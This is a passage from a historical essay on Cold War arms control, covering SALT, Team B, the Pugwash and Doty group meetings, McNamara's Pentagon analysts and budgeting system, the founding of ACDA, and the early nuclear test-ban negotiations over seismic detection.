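The imbalance may have mattered more for MIRVs, the multiple warheads that SALT I left unlimited. Garthoff said in an interview at the National Security Archive that talks with former Soviet negotiators had convinced him that Moscow had not yet decided whether to accept a ban. A Soviet group like RAND might have warned early that these warheads would make both sides' missiles more vulnerable. But the United States had people who gave this warning. Smith pressed Nixon for a ban several times, and the administration offered one only on terms it could expect the Soviet Union to refuse. Better civilian experts in Moscow would have had to overcome the same kind of military resistance.

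The Soviet team had one advantage over the American team in its continuity. General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs throughout SALT II, told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that most of the Soviet negotiators had also worked on SALT I, while several American departments changed their representatives every year or two. Garthoff and General Allison both lost their places on the American delegation in early 1973.

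### Different doctrine or ignorance

Some Soviet positions that frustrated the Americans came more from the Soviet Union's different situation than from a failure to understand strategy. Soviet negotiators wanted to count American aircraft in Europe as strategic weapons because the aircraft could reach the Soviet Union, and the Americans refused. A Soviet general told Smith that a German plane had bombed the hospital where he lay wounded during the Second World War, and that he had not asked whether the plane was strategic or tactical. Smith thought the Soviet concern about the aircraft was reasonable.

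Soviet negotiators also understood the case against missile defense better than the Americans expected. Smith recalled his surprise at how bluntly they argued, even at the first session, that such defenses could set off a race between defensive and offensive weapons. They said they had once considered missile defenses humane but had changed their minds. Other participants remember a slower change. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat quoted by Nazarkin, says the Soviet Union at first preferred to limit offensive weapons, and a Soviet military expert recalls in WGBH's *Interview with Yuriy Lebedev* (1986) that both delegations at first preferred this too. Soviet officials may have accepted the argument before they agreed to base a treaty on it.

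American analysts could make the opposite mistake of assuming that the Soviet military thought as they did. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, US intelligence estimates concentrated on what Soviet forces could do and mostly relied on assumptions about Soviet strategy. In 1976 the Ford administration brought in an outside panel, Team B, to challenge the estimates. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with exposing this "mirror-imaging". Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the panel's influence on later estimates, which portrayed the Soviet Union as rejecting American ideas of stability and aiming to fight and win a nuclear war.

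Team B was right that a Soviet officer could understand the American theory and still reject it, but its view of Soviet intentions is much less convincing. The New York Review of Books reported that Garthoff and the diplomat George Kennan thought the boasts about victory in Soviet publications were largely domestic propaganda, and that Soviet leaders privately knew a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Evidence from Soviet officials later supported them. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1972 briefing for Soviet leaders on an imaginary American attack that killed 80 million of their citizens. A general who was there remembered Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembling when asked to push a button and checking that it was only an exercise.

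We cannot infer the General Staff's plans from Brezhnev's fear. He later declared publicly that the Soviet Union did not believe anyone could win a nuclear war, but Tsypkin, writing as Soviet secrecy was loosening, reports an official admission that this declaration had not changed the real plans for fighting and winning one. American officers also doubted the strategists' theories. General Allison said he never accepted the term "mutual assured destruction", which he thought academics had invented. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes recent scholars who argue that Washington used SALT to compete. But American civilians with security clearances could challenge their generals' plans during the talks. The Soviet admission came years later, from civilian officials rather than the military.

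## How Pugwash and related meetings carried ideas between the two sides

Soviet scientists could read what Americans published about nuclear strategy, but before 1957 they had almost no chance to question the people who wrote it. The Pugwash conferences gave them that chance, as did a smaller Soviet-American study group that developed alongside them. Two ideas discussed at these meetings later appeared in Soviet negotiating positions: a plan for automatic stations to detect nuclear tests, and the argument that missile defenses speed up an arms race. The ideas are fairly easy to trace, but it is much harder to tell whether the meetings changed Soviet leaders' decisions.

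### From a manifesto to a conference

On July 9, 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. It had eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein. Russell, a firm anticommunist, had worked on it with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist. The manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb had put humanity in "universal peril" and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

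The meeting took two years to arrange. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, offered to host it in Delhi in December 1956, but the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising prevented this, according to The Caravan. Russell then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, to pay for a conference in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* says the organizers' most perplexing problem was finding a politically balanced group. Twenty-two scientists attended in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union.

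The manifesto addressed the whole world, but the organization that grew out of the conference worked quietly. Its founders wanted people whose own governments would listen to them, so Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, call it "avowedly elitist". By 1967, about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

### Who came and what they could say

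Pugwash's leaders, a small group called the Continuing Committee, decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. Pugwash had no formal members, and a scientist who attended one year could not count on an invitation the next. From 1961 the conferences included working groups, which could examine a technical question in more detail than a full session. Participants were supposed to pass on what they learned, discreetly and through their political contacts at home.

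Participants attended Pugwash meetings as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves," as Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organization, put it. He and his colleagues believed that scientists' shared methods and standards would let them set national loyalties aside for a few days. Kraft and Sachse treat this belief as a useful myth. Participants kept taking their countries' positions, but the belief gave them a reason to meet and to treat each other honorably.

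Soviet participants had much less freedom than Americans because their government controlled who could attend and monitored what they said, especially in the early years. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study by Rani on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the historian Fabian Lüscher on how they coped. They could lose their places if they contradicted Moscow too loudly, but Western scientists would stop taking them seriously if they only repeated the official position.

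Western critics called the Western participants naive, or communist "stooges". The critics had some grounds for suspicion, since the Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and was supporting other peace conferences for the same purpose. The Pugwash leaders replied that they were politically neutral. They were careful with the word "peace", which many Westerners associated with Soviet propaganda, and tried to invite Western scientists from both left and right, including some with government ties. One of the founders, the physicist Eric Burhop, stepped back because he feared his left-wing views would damage Pugwash's reputation.

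These precautions did little to satisfy the critics. A better answer to them is that Moscow could not control who persuaded whom. American participants spent years arguing against the official Soviet view on missile defense, and the Soviet officials who monitored the conferences for their own purposes would have come across those arguments too.

### The black-box proposal

By 1962 negotiations on a nuclear test ban had stalled over how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors on its territory, and the United States and Britain did not want to rely on distant instruments alone. Three American and three Soviet scientists who attended that year's Pugwash conference suggested a compromise, which Prime Minister Harold Macmillan discussed in the British Parliament in November, according to Hansard (1962).

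They proposed unmanned seismic stations, soon known as black boxes. Each country would allow stations with sealed recording equipment in its main earthquake zones. The Federation of American Scientists explained in a newsletter that the equipment and data collection would be under some form of international or "other side" supervision. The seals would presumably make tampering obvious, and the host country would not have to accept a permanent foreign staff.

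Soviet negotiators took up the idea within months, and by December they had offered to put three black boxes on Soviet territory and let international personnel visit them. Moscow saw the boxes as a way out of the dispute over inspections, but Washington wanted them in addition to inspections. Britain agreed with Washington that someone would still have to visit the sites of doubtful events. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that the stations would help to detect and sometimes identify suspicious events but "could not identify all seismic events".

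The talks then stalled over how many inspections to allow each year. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in 1963 that the Soviet Union would accept three and that the United States had come down to seven. The treaty signed that August left underground tests legal, so it needed neither inspections nor black boxes.

The black boxes are the clearest case of a proposal that went from a Pugwash conference to a negotiating table. They are weak evidence that Pugwash could change Soviet minds, because the idea suited Moscow's existing wish for fewer inspectors. It is also unclear whether Pugwash discussions inspired Gromyko's 1962 proposal to let each superpower keep a small nuclear force during disarmament. Pugwash (1964) had "little doubt" in its own newsletter that they did, and the physicist P. M. S. Blackett had raised the subject at a Pugwash conference in 1962, but Gromyko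 may have had other reasons.

### The Doty group

Some Americans also wanted a smaller forum where they could talk to Soviet scientists without participants from 20 other countries. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)* dates the first efforts to create one to 1961. Donald Brennan, who had edited the *Daedalus* issue on arms control, led them in 1962. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had served on PSAC, took over in 1963 and got funding from the Ford Foundation. His Soviet counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who also became chair of the Soviet Pugwash committee.

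The group first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964 for off-the-record discussions of international tension, missile defense and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jeremy Stone, then a young researcher, recalls in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Jeremy Stone (FAS)* (1995) that the organizers offered him $1,000 to present a paper there. His listeners included Millionshchikov and a Soviet general who was also a historian.

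The best record of how such meetings worked comes from three days of unofficial talks in Moscow in December 1967. The Americans prepared by meeting US officials, including Raymond Garthoff and Morton Halperin, on December 5, so they knew what their government wanted. According to the *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost everyone in the American group thought the most useful result would be Soviet agreement to official talks.

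The discussions could reach both governments through the people who attended. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* names seven Americans, including Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor who was advising the White House. The Soviet participants included Aleksandr Shchukin, a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the commission that oversaw the weapons industry. A first deputy defense minister, a colonel general from the General Staff and a KGB colonel were among the observers, who sat in the back row and took no part in the discussion. The Soviet military could therefore hear the discussion directly, with little need for reports from the Soviet scientists.

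Doty opened by saying that the Americans would speak as individuals and would point out, where necessary, how their views differed from the administration's. *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' minutes, shows that the two sides shared information unevenly. Doty gave the size of the American force, about 2,200 missiles and bombers, and asked at what level the Soviet Union would be willing to stop building. Millionshchikov replied that reductions were mainly a matter of confidence. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, asked what a Soviet defense line near Tallinn was for and whether the Soviet Union was aiming for equality or for the ability to strike first. He warned that without answers the United States would assume the worst and overreact.

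Discussion of the Vietnam War took up all of the second day and part of the third. Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while the United States was fighting there. Franklin Long, a chemist on PSAC, admitted that the Americans were also limited in their ability to pass messages to their government. When he had sent a memo about the war to people he knew in Washington, they told him his views were already well known and would not get far unless he had something new to say.

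### How the argument against missile defense reached Moscow

The American electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defense at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. They said that a country facing a missile defense would build more missiles to get through it, so both countries would spend more and neither would be safer. A conference paper could reach people without security clearances. Gell-Mann recalled in an interview that a classified report favoring restraint had little influence because too few important people were cleared to read it.

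The Soviet participants rejected the idea. Millionshchikov recalled in 1967 that they had not thought it worth analyzing, because they took it for granted that nobody could ban defenses and leave offensive weapons alone. After the destruction of the Second World War, he said, they could not have proposed this to the Soviet public, "let alone to ourselves".

Some Soviet participants probably changed their minds over the following years. Rani, drawing mostly on research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, says the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, evidently Millionshchikov, went from deep skepticism in January 1964 to some sympathy later that year. Two American scientists who knew him before and after the change thought informal meetings in between had persuaded him. At a 1967 Pugwash conference, a leading Soviet scientist who favored limiting missile defenses argued with a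 Soviet military official who opposed it, in front of their foreign colleagues.

According to the minutes of the Moscow meeting, Millionshchikov said that it was the Americans who had changed, and that he was very satisfied with the change. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry, also thought the American position was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. In 1964 the Americans had wanted to limit defenses separately, but now they agreed to discuss defensive and offensive weapons together, as the Soviet Union had long demanded. Millionshchikov had an obvious reason to describe it this way with generals sitting behind him, but each side had moved toward the other. Wiesner conceded that the Americans had only begun to study the problem in 1964, and SALT eventually covered both kinds of weapons.

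Shchukin asked whether missile defenses had really led to MIRVs. Rathjens said that the United States was putting multiple warheads on its missiles in response to Soviet defenses, even if this was an overreaction. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, doubted that the connection was so close. He thought each country would keep improving the range, accuracy and power of its missiles whatever the other side did, and that defenses might affect only how many it built. Shchukin agreed with him and repeated the Soviet view that defending one's country was perfectly moral. Blagonravov had a point. Rani notes that the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing rapidly after the ABM Treaty and doubts that it would have grown much faster without the treaty.

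The Soviet scientists understood American theory well enough to use it in arguments against the Americans. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked why the Americans worried about mobile Soviet land missiles when they had for years praised their own missile submarines because an enemy could not destroy them. Rathjens replied that submarines were large and the other side could count them during production, while mobile land missiles were harder to see. His answer was reasonable, but it changed the subject from whether weapons could survive an attack to whether the other side could verify their number.

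### Whether the meetings changed Soviet policy

Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, makes the fullest case that these meetings carried ideas between the two sides. After working in Russian archives and interviewing activists and policymakers, he concluded that international networks like Pugwash sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet policy by bringing information and ideas into a closed society. His argument about missile defense depends on the scientists' access to Soviet leaders, either directly or through senior colleagues. The leaders came to understand the case against missile defense in the years when the scientists were making it. Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, also credits Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to persuade their government.

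Direct evidence of what the scientists told Soviet leaders is scarce. According to the interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista* (1994), Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. Much of the other evidence comes from American participants, who would naturally like to think their efforts worked. One useful hint comes from the 1967 minutes, in which Millionshchikov said that if he took Wiesner's questions to a Soviet leader, he would be examined like a student, and he did not want to go until he could answer. He evidently thought such a conversation was possible, but he had not yet had it.

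Soviet leaders could also have learned the argument without scientists passing it on. In the same month as the Udaipur conference, William Foster had lunch with Dobrynin and suggested giving up large missile defenses. Nazarkin records that Foster also told Dobrynin a major system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion.

Cost gave the Soviet Union a good reason for restraint, but it does not fully explain why Moscow started building a missile defense and then agreed to limit it. The Spectator (1967) pointed out that the Soviet Union would always lose a spending contest with the United States, and that it had favored agreed limits on strategic weapons well before missile defense became an issue.

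Technical failure explains the change better. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, wrote that a very small number of missiles using decoys could probably overwhelm the defenses around Moscow. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), the system could cope with only six or seven incoming missiles. If Soviet leaders knew how poor it was, they gave up little by limiting it. Meanwhile, by the end of 1967 the United States had decided to deploy a thin missile defense and was developing a more advanced one. A treaty would stop the Americans from building a system that might work better, and Soviet leaders could want that without accepting any theory of strategic stability.

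Rani thinks Soviet leaders were about equally likely to have already given up on missile defense or to still have some hope for it. If they had given up, they would probably have accepted limits without the scientists, but if they still had hope, the scientists' advice may have been decisive. Rani still counts the treaty as a success for unofficial diplomacy, which seems too generous if the odds are even, especially since Rani chose Pugwash because it was likely to show such diplomacy at its best. The evidence that the meetings changed some Soviet scientists' views is much stronger than the evidence that they changed Soviet policy.

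The participants were not sure they had achieved much. The geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained at the 1967 meeting that governments had not put a single Pugwash proposal into effect. Within two years, however, two people who heard him were in a position to change that. Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser, and Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation to SALT.

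## How the Kennedy administration recruited defense intellectuals

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he and his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, hired economists, lawyers and scientists from RAND, Harvard and MIT. Several were "defense intellectuals," civilians who studied nuclear strategy professionally. The RAND economists went mainly to the Pentagon, where they gained a lot of influence over which weapons the country bought. Arms control got its own agency that September, with far less money than the Pentagon and a director who had already held high office.

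### Routes into office

During the 1960 campaign, Kennedy, a senator from Massachusetts, took advice from Harvard and MIT professors. He accused Eisenhower of neglecting arms control, and in March 1960 he proposed a government institute to research it. He also asked Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, to lead a committee on reorganizing the Pentagon. The committee's findings resembled those of *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, a 1960 book by the RAND economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean that criticized how the Pentagon managed its money.

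McNamara had been president of the Ford Motor Company for only a few weeks when Kennedy chose him. As Ford's comptroller, he had turned a financial staff that tracked manufacturing costs into one that also did planning and forecasting. Hitch wanted something similar for the Pentagon, and McNamara made him its comptroller.

Hitch then recruited Alain Enthoven, a younger RAND economist. In *Oral History Transcript* (1968), Enthoven recalled complaining to Hitch in 1959 that RAND's studies were good but seemed to end up "in the files". Hitch suggested that he take a year's leave and see the Pentagon for himself. Enthoven started work in its research and engineering office in May 1960, while Eisenhower was still president, and Hitch phoned him almost as soon as McNamara had made his choice.

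| Recruit | Earlier work | Post under Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Hitch | Head of economics at RAND | Pentagon comptroller, from February 1961 |
| Alain Enthoven | RAND economist | Head of systems analysis under Hitch, from 1961 |
| Henry Rowen | RAND economist | Deputy assistant secretary of defense, from 1961 |
| William Kaufmann | RAND strategist | Pentagon consultant, from 1961 |
| Jerome Wiesner | MIT engineer and PSAC member | Science adviser, from January 1961 |
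| McGeorge Bundy | Harvard dean | National security adviser, from January 1961 |
| Carl Kaysen | Harvard economist | Joined Bundy's staff in 1961 and became his deputy |
| John McNaughton | Harvard law professor | Deputy assistant secretary of defense for arms control, from 1961 |
| Paul Nitze | Senior State Department official under Truman | Assistant secretary of defense, from January 1961 |

The RAND recruits and Wiesner already knew a great deal about bombers and missiles. Bundy, a university administrator, and McNaughton, a lawyer, probably had to learn much of the technical detail in office. Nitze, who supervised Rowen and McNaughton, had long experience of getting policies through the government.

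Bundy and Wiesner could speak to Kennedy directly. Enthoven met him only once, at a medal ceremony in June 1963, so his analyses had to reach the president through Hitch and McNamara. Those analyses became more influential after an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. The National Interest's *Field Marshal McNamara* recounts that Kennedy privately blamed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, and that McNamara increasingly turned to his civilian analysts for real guidance.

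### The new budgeting system

Before 1961 the military services planned by mission, unit and weapon, while civilians prepared the budget by categories such as personnel, procurement and construction. A secretary of defense could see how much the Air Force would spend on procurement, but not how much the country was spending on its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it was hard to tell whether the Navy's submarines could provide that ability more cheaply than the Air Force's bombers.

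According to the Secretary of Defense's historical office, the military services usually led weapons acquisition under Eisenhower, who limited total spending. But civilians had some influence. Wilfred McNeil, the comptroller from 1947 to 1959, influenced so many weapons choices that his critics sought a law barring him from exercising "judgment" in military matters.

Hitch and McNamara kept the old budget headings but added a stage called programming between planning and budgeting, creating the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS). In this stage, analysts grouped spending by purpose, so they could compare missiles and bombers meant for the same mission even if they belonged to different services. *Program Budgeting* (Novick, 1962) describes this as planning by outputs, such as forces and weapon systems, instead of inputs, such as personnel and construction. From 1962, a Five-Year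 Defense Program recorded what McNamara had approved, and a service that wanted to change it had to send him a formal proposal.

The system followed a yearly cycle:

1. In early spring the Joint Chiefs recommended a strategy and the forces to carry it out.
2. McNamara reviewed their plan and sent back tentative decisions, to which the services could propose changes.
3. His analysts sorted hundreds of items by mission and compared the costs and effectiveness of the alternatives.
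4. In early autumn the analysts circulated draft memorandums to the president that explained which forces McNamara preferred and why. The chiefs and the services criticized the drafts, and McNamara decided what to revise.
5. At the end of the year McNamara and the chiefs met the president for a final review.

The draft memorandums gave the analysts much of their power. A service that wanted more bombers now had to answer a detailed civilian argument against them, and the president would read that argument in the form McNamara chose. The number of memorandums grew from three in 1961 to 16 by 1968.

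To compare weapons, the analysts used methods that RAND's economists had developed. They added up what a weapon would cost over its whole life, including training and maintenance, and gave less weight to spending in later years. Suppose a bomber costs $10 million to buy and $2 million a year to operate for ten years, while a missile costs $15 million to buy and $0.5 million a year to operate. With future spending discounted at 5 percent a year, the bomber costs about $25 million in total and the missile about $19 million, even though the bomber is cheaper to buy.

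The analysts also had to estimate how much damage each weapon would do in a war. A weapon might have an 80 percent chance of surviving an attack, a 70 percent chance of working and a 90 percent chance of getting through enemy defenses. Multiplied together, these give it about a 50 percent chance of reaching its target. If the true figures were 60, 60 and 70 percent, the chance would be only 25 percent. Because errors in the same direction compound, the analysts ran optimistic, middle and pessimistic cases.

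The first big test came in 1961, over the size of the nuclear force. McNamara let the Joint Chiefs make the first proposal, but in August they sent him a memorandum in which they disagreed about how many of every major weapon to buy. He asked them to try again, and they came back with the same disagreements. In September he circulated a memorandum by Hitch's analysts, who calculated that the services' larger forces would cost an extra $10 billion and destroy very few additional targets. They found that the country could buy 250 Minuteman missiles in scattered, protected silos, or six Polaris submarines carrying 96 missiles in total, for the price of 45 more B-52 bombers.

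McNamara eventually capped the force at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 630 B-52s and 41 Polaris submarines. The Minutemen made up most of the American land-based launchers that SALT I later froze. The analysts had helped limit American missiles years before any treaty did, but the administration had started the buildup they were restraining. New defense funding for fiscal year 1962 came to $49.4 billion, up from the $43.7 billion Eisenhower had requested.

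McNamara also used his new control to stop weapons programs early. After he cut the B-70 bomber back to a few prototypes, the chiefs asked for $10 million to begin defining another bomber. He refused because he feared it would commit the country to spending up to $2 billion on development and then $6 billion to $8 billion on production. He also had an official inspect the B-70 plant every three months in case the Air Force was quietly preparing for full production.

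None of this required new legislation, because a 1958 law had already given the secretary more authority over the services. John Rubel, a senior Pentagon research official, remarked that one man could make an "enormous difference" without changing the laws.

### Why officers and members of Congress objected

According to a reply to Enthoven in American Heritage's *Military Vs. Civilian* (2024), most of the military staff initially supported McNamara's young civilian analysts, known as the "Whiz Kids", because they hoped to eliminate duplication among the services. In this account, the analysts found after about a year that Congress was too hard to persuade, and began to take over the work of generals and admirals instead.

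Senior officers objected that the analysts lacked military experience. General Thomas White, a retired Air Force chief of staff, said he was "profoundly apprehensive" about "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" defense intellectuals. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Enthoven told an Air Force general who challenged his analysis, "General, I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." That was a good reply about nuclear war, but it works less well for submarines or fighter aircraft, where officers did have relevant experience. The analysts went on to apply their methods to almost every kind of force.

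Other complaints were about who had control. Acquisition Talk's *How Robert McNamara forced a policy of “program birth control” on the DoD* (2020) relates that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, joked that McNamara's plan to examine each weapon's numbers, schedule and total cost on paper sounded like "program birth control". McNamara said that military requirements, rather than Eisenhower's arbitrary ceilings, now determined the budget. Some officers asked what difference that made if McNamara decided the requirements.

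The military services had many allies in Congress, and in May 1968 members of the House Armed Services Committee questioned Enthoven harshly. Representative Samuel Stratton asked how Enthoven's office could claim to know better than the Navy where to put attack submarines. Enthoven answered that he only made recommendations and that the secretary decided. Representative Porter Hardy said Enthoven was "the most dangerous man we have in Government today" if, as Hardy had heard, the analyses included no significant military advice.

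Enthoven thought the analysts were valuable because they were independent. He argued that officers had limited freedom to disagree with their services, while civilians without a service to defend could ask harder questions. The chiefs' failure to settle their differences in 1961 supports him. But Enthoven had been at least as independent at RAND, where he thought his studies had no effect. Unlike RAND or the Joint Chiefs, the analysts could now compare weapons across all the services for a secretary who was prepared to act on the results.

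McKean, who had written the 1960 book with Hitch, made a more troubling criticism in 1964. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *How DoD policy-making became over-simplified* (2020), he warned that a dominant group tends to overlook options and uncertainties that others would take seriously. The system did lose some of its value as a check on bad arguments. By 1967 many military leaders believed that the draft memorandums existed to justify forces McNamara had already chosen. The services had learned to produce their own cost comparisons. One Air Force general said, "Our program is cost-effective no matter what the cost," and the services often picked data to support what they wanted.

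McNamara tried to make sure the analysts would outlast him. When Hitch left in 1965, McNamara expected future comptrollers to be accountants with little interest in strategy, so he gave systems analysis its own office and made Enthoven an assistant secretary. After McNamara left in February 1968, the services regained some of their control over decisions, but the Pentagon kept the basic budgeting system.

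### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Most of the RAND recruits worked for the Defense Department, whose main business was preparing for war, and Kennedy wanted a separate organization for arms control. In 1960 Eisenhower had created a small office inside the State Department, the US Disarmament Administration. James Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, describes it as essentially a response to Kennedy's criticism during the campaign. John McCloy, an elder statesman respected in both parties, oversaw the drafting of a law to replace the office. The Senate passed it 73 to 14 and the House 290 to 54.

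Kennedy signed the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* on September 26, 1961. It created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) to conduct research, prepare for and manage negotiations, inform the public and help run any inspection system a treaty might require. The director could pay universities and other outside organizations for studies on subjects ranging from nuclear test detection to the effects of disarmament on industry. This was close to what the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) had asked for after the surprise attack conference.

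The law defined "arms control" and "disarmament" together, as the limitation or elimination of weapons under international agreements. Schelling had argued that much useful arms control needed no agreement, but the law's definition left such informal restraint largely outside ACDA's remit. Decisions such as McNamara's cap on missiles stayed with the Pentagon.

Congress also restricted the agency in other ways. The director was the principal adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state, but worked under the secretary's direction. The government could not commit to reducing American forces except by treaty or a further act of Congress. Employees and consultants had to pass a full background investigation before starting work. Congress authorized $10 million for the agency, with no deadline for spending it, while the Pentagon's new funding for that year alone was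 nearly 5,000 times as much.

The first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was William Foster, who had led the American delegation to the surprise attack conference and had been deputy secretary of defense under Truman. Foster was a Republican, and Krepon writes in *ACDA* that the administration chose prominent Republicans to show that the agency would stay within the political mainstream. Critics still believed that every step it proposed would lead to disarmament. Foster later said in The Foreign Service Journal's *The Man Who Made Arms Control 'Respectable'* that Kennedy's support had made arms control "respectable."

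ACDA inherited the diplomats from the Disarmament Administration and added a strong team of scientists, which the State Department lacked. Franklin Long, a chemist who later joined the 1967 Moscow talks, ran ACDA's science bureau. Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, was good at dealing with Congress. The agency could therefore work out the technical, legal and political sides of a treaty without waiting for a larger department to take it up.

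Goodby, who worked on the test ban at the agency, admits that it had serious weaknesses. Its staff was a tiny fraction of the size of the Pentagon's or the State Department's, and its small size and narrow purpose limited the careers it could offer. He believes that opponents of its original purpose captured it at times. Other departments opened their own arms control offices, partly to compete with it, but Goodby counts this as a success because they started paying attention to the subject. The agency also needed a president who wanted its advice. In 1999, the government merged it into the State Department.

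In the summer of 1962, William Foster's staff at the Kennedy administration's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drafted a treaty to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones, although hardly anyone in Washington thought the Soviet Union would accept it.

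## The test-ban negotiations, 1958–1963

The draft exempted underground tests because American and Soviet experts had argued for four years about whether anyone could tell a secret one from an earthquake. Other tests were easier to detect. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, and instruments can pick up even a small explosion in the ocean from 10,000 kilometers away. Other countries may be able to detect an explosion deep underground only from the shaking it causes, and earthquakes also shake the ground every day.

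Public demand for a test ban came from fear of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. That May, according to the National Security Archive (2003), Eisenhower complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He was interested in stopping the tests, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed the weapons, thought testing kept the United States ahead.

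On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier. Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out how to monitor a ban. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political question and not a scientific one, but he accepted the proposal in May.

### The Conference of Experts

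The scientists met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the three American delegates were deliberately chosen to balance views on a ban. Ernest Lawrence opposed one, Robert Bacher moderately favored one, and the chairman, James Fisk, was neutral. The only American diplomats there were three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior Foreign Ministry official.

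The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should drop first at some stations. The Western team wanted at least five stations to get a clear reading of each event. It calculated that identifying explosions as small as one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) would take about 650 stations worldwide, but the Soviets proposed about 100.

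The experts compromised on a threshold of five kilotons and a network of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships. The network would correctly identify about 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That left 20 to 100 unidentified events a year, which someone would have to inspect. The experts based these figures on seismic data from a single contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the previous September.

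In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, Herbert Scoville writes that many American delegates arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a weak monitoring system so it could keep testing in secret. The Western representatives he spoke to changed their minds after the Soviets pressed for a network that could detect one-kiloton explosions and accepted foreign observers on sampling flights, 15 to 20 control posts on their territory and the principle of inspection. Scoville predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a ban rather than risk being caught cheating.

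The conference did not settle who would staff the posts or whether a country could veto an inspection of its territory. Even so, Eisenhower called its finding "a most important conclusion" because the Soviet experts had agreed to it. The day after the conference ended, he offered to stop testing for a year once formal negotiations began on October 31. All three nuclear powers rushed to carry out more tests before that date.

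### Magnitude and yield

The dispute that followed was about how strongly a given explosion shakes the ground. Seismologists describe the size of the waves by a magnitude, on a scale where each additional unit means waves ten times as large. An explosion's yield is the energy it releases. At the Soviet Union's main underground test site, where the rock is hard, seismologists later found that magnitude (m) depends on yield in kilotons (Y) as follows:

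m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

For a five-kiloton explosion, log₁₀(5) is about 0.70, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.52, or about 5.0. If the tester could make the waves 70 times smaller, the magnitude would fall by log₁₀(70), or about 1.85, to 3.1.

An explosion produces weaker seismic waves in softer rock. A similar formula for the softer rock at the Nevada test site, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y), gives a five-kiloton explosion a magnitude of only 4.5, with waves about a third as large as in the harder rock. Anyone who used Nevada data to judge Soviet tests would therefore overestimate how hard they were to detect.

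Tests with small magnitudes were a problem because small earthquakes are common. An American estimate from 1962 put the number of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union at about 40 a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above magnitude 4.0. Misjudging a test's magnitude by half a unit could greatly change the number of earthquakes that inspectors might confuse with it.

### New data from Nevada

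In October 1958, just before the negotiations opened, the United States held a series of tests called Hardtack II, several of them underground. Air Force analysts concluded from the recordings that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic. On January 5, 1959, the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the proposed network could reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, expected Moscow to take this as a breach of faith. The Soviets called it a diversion and refused for most of the year to discuss the data.

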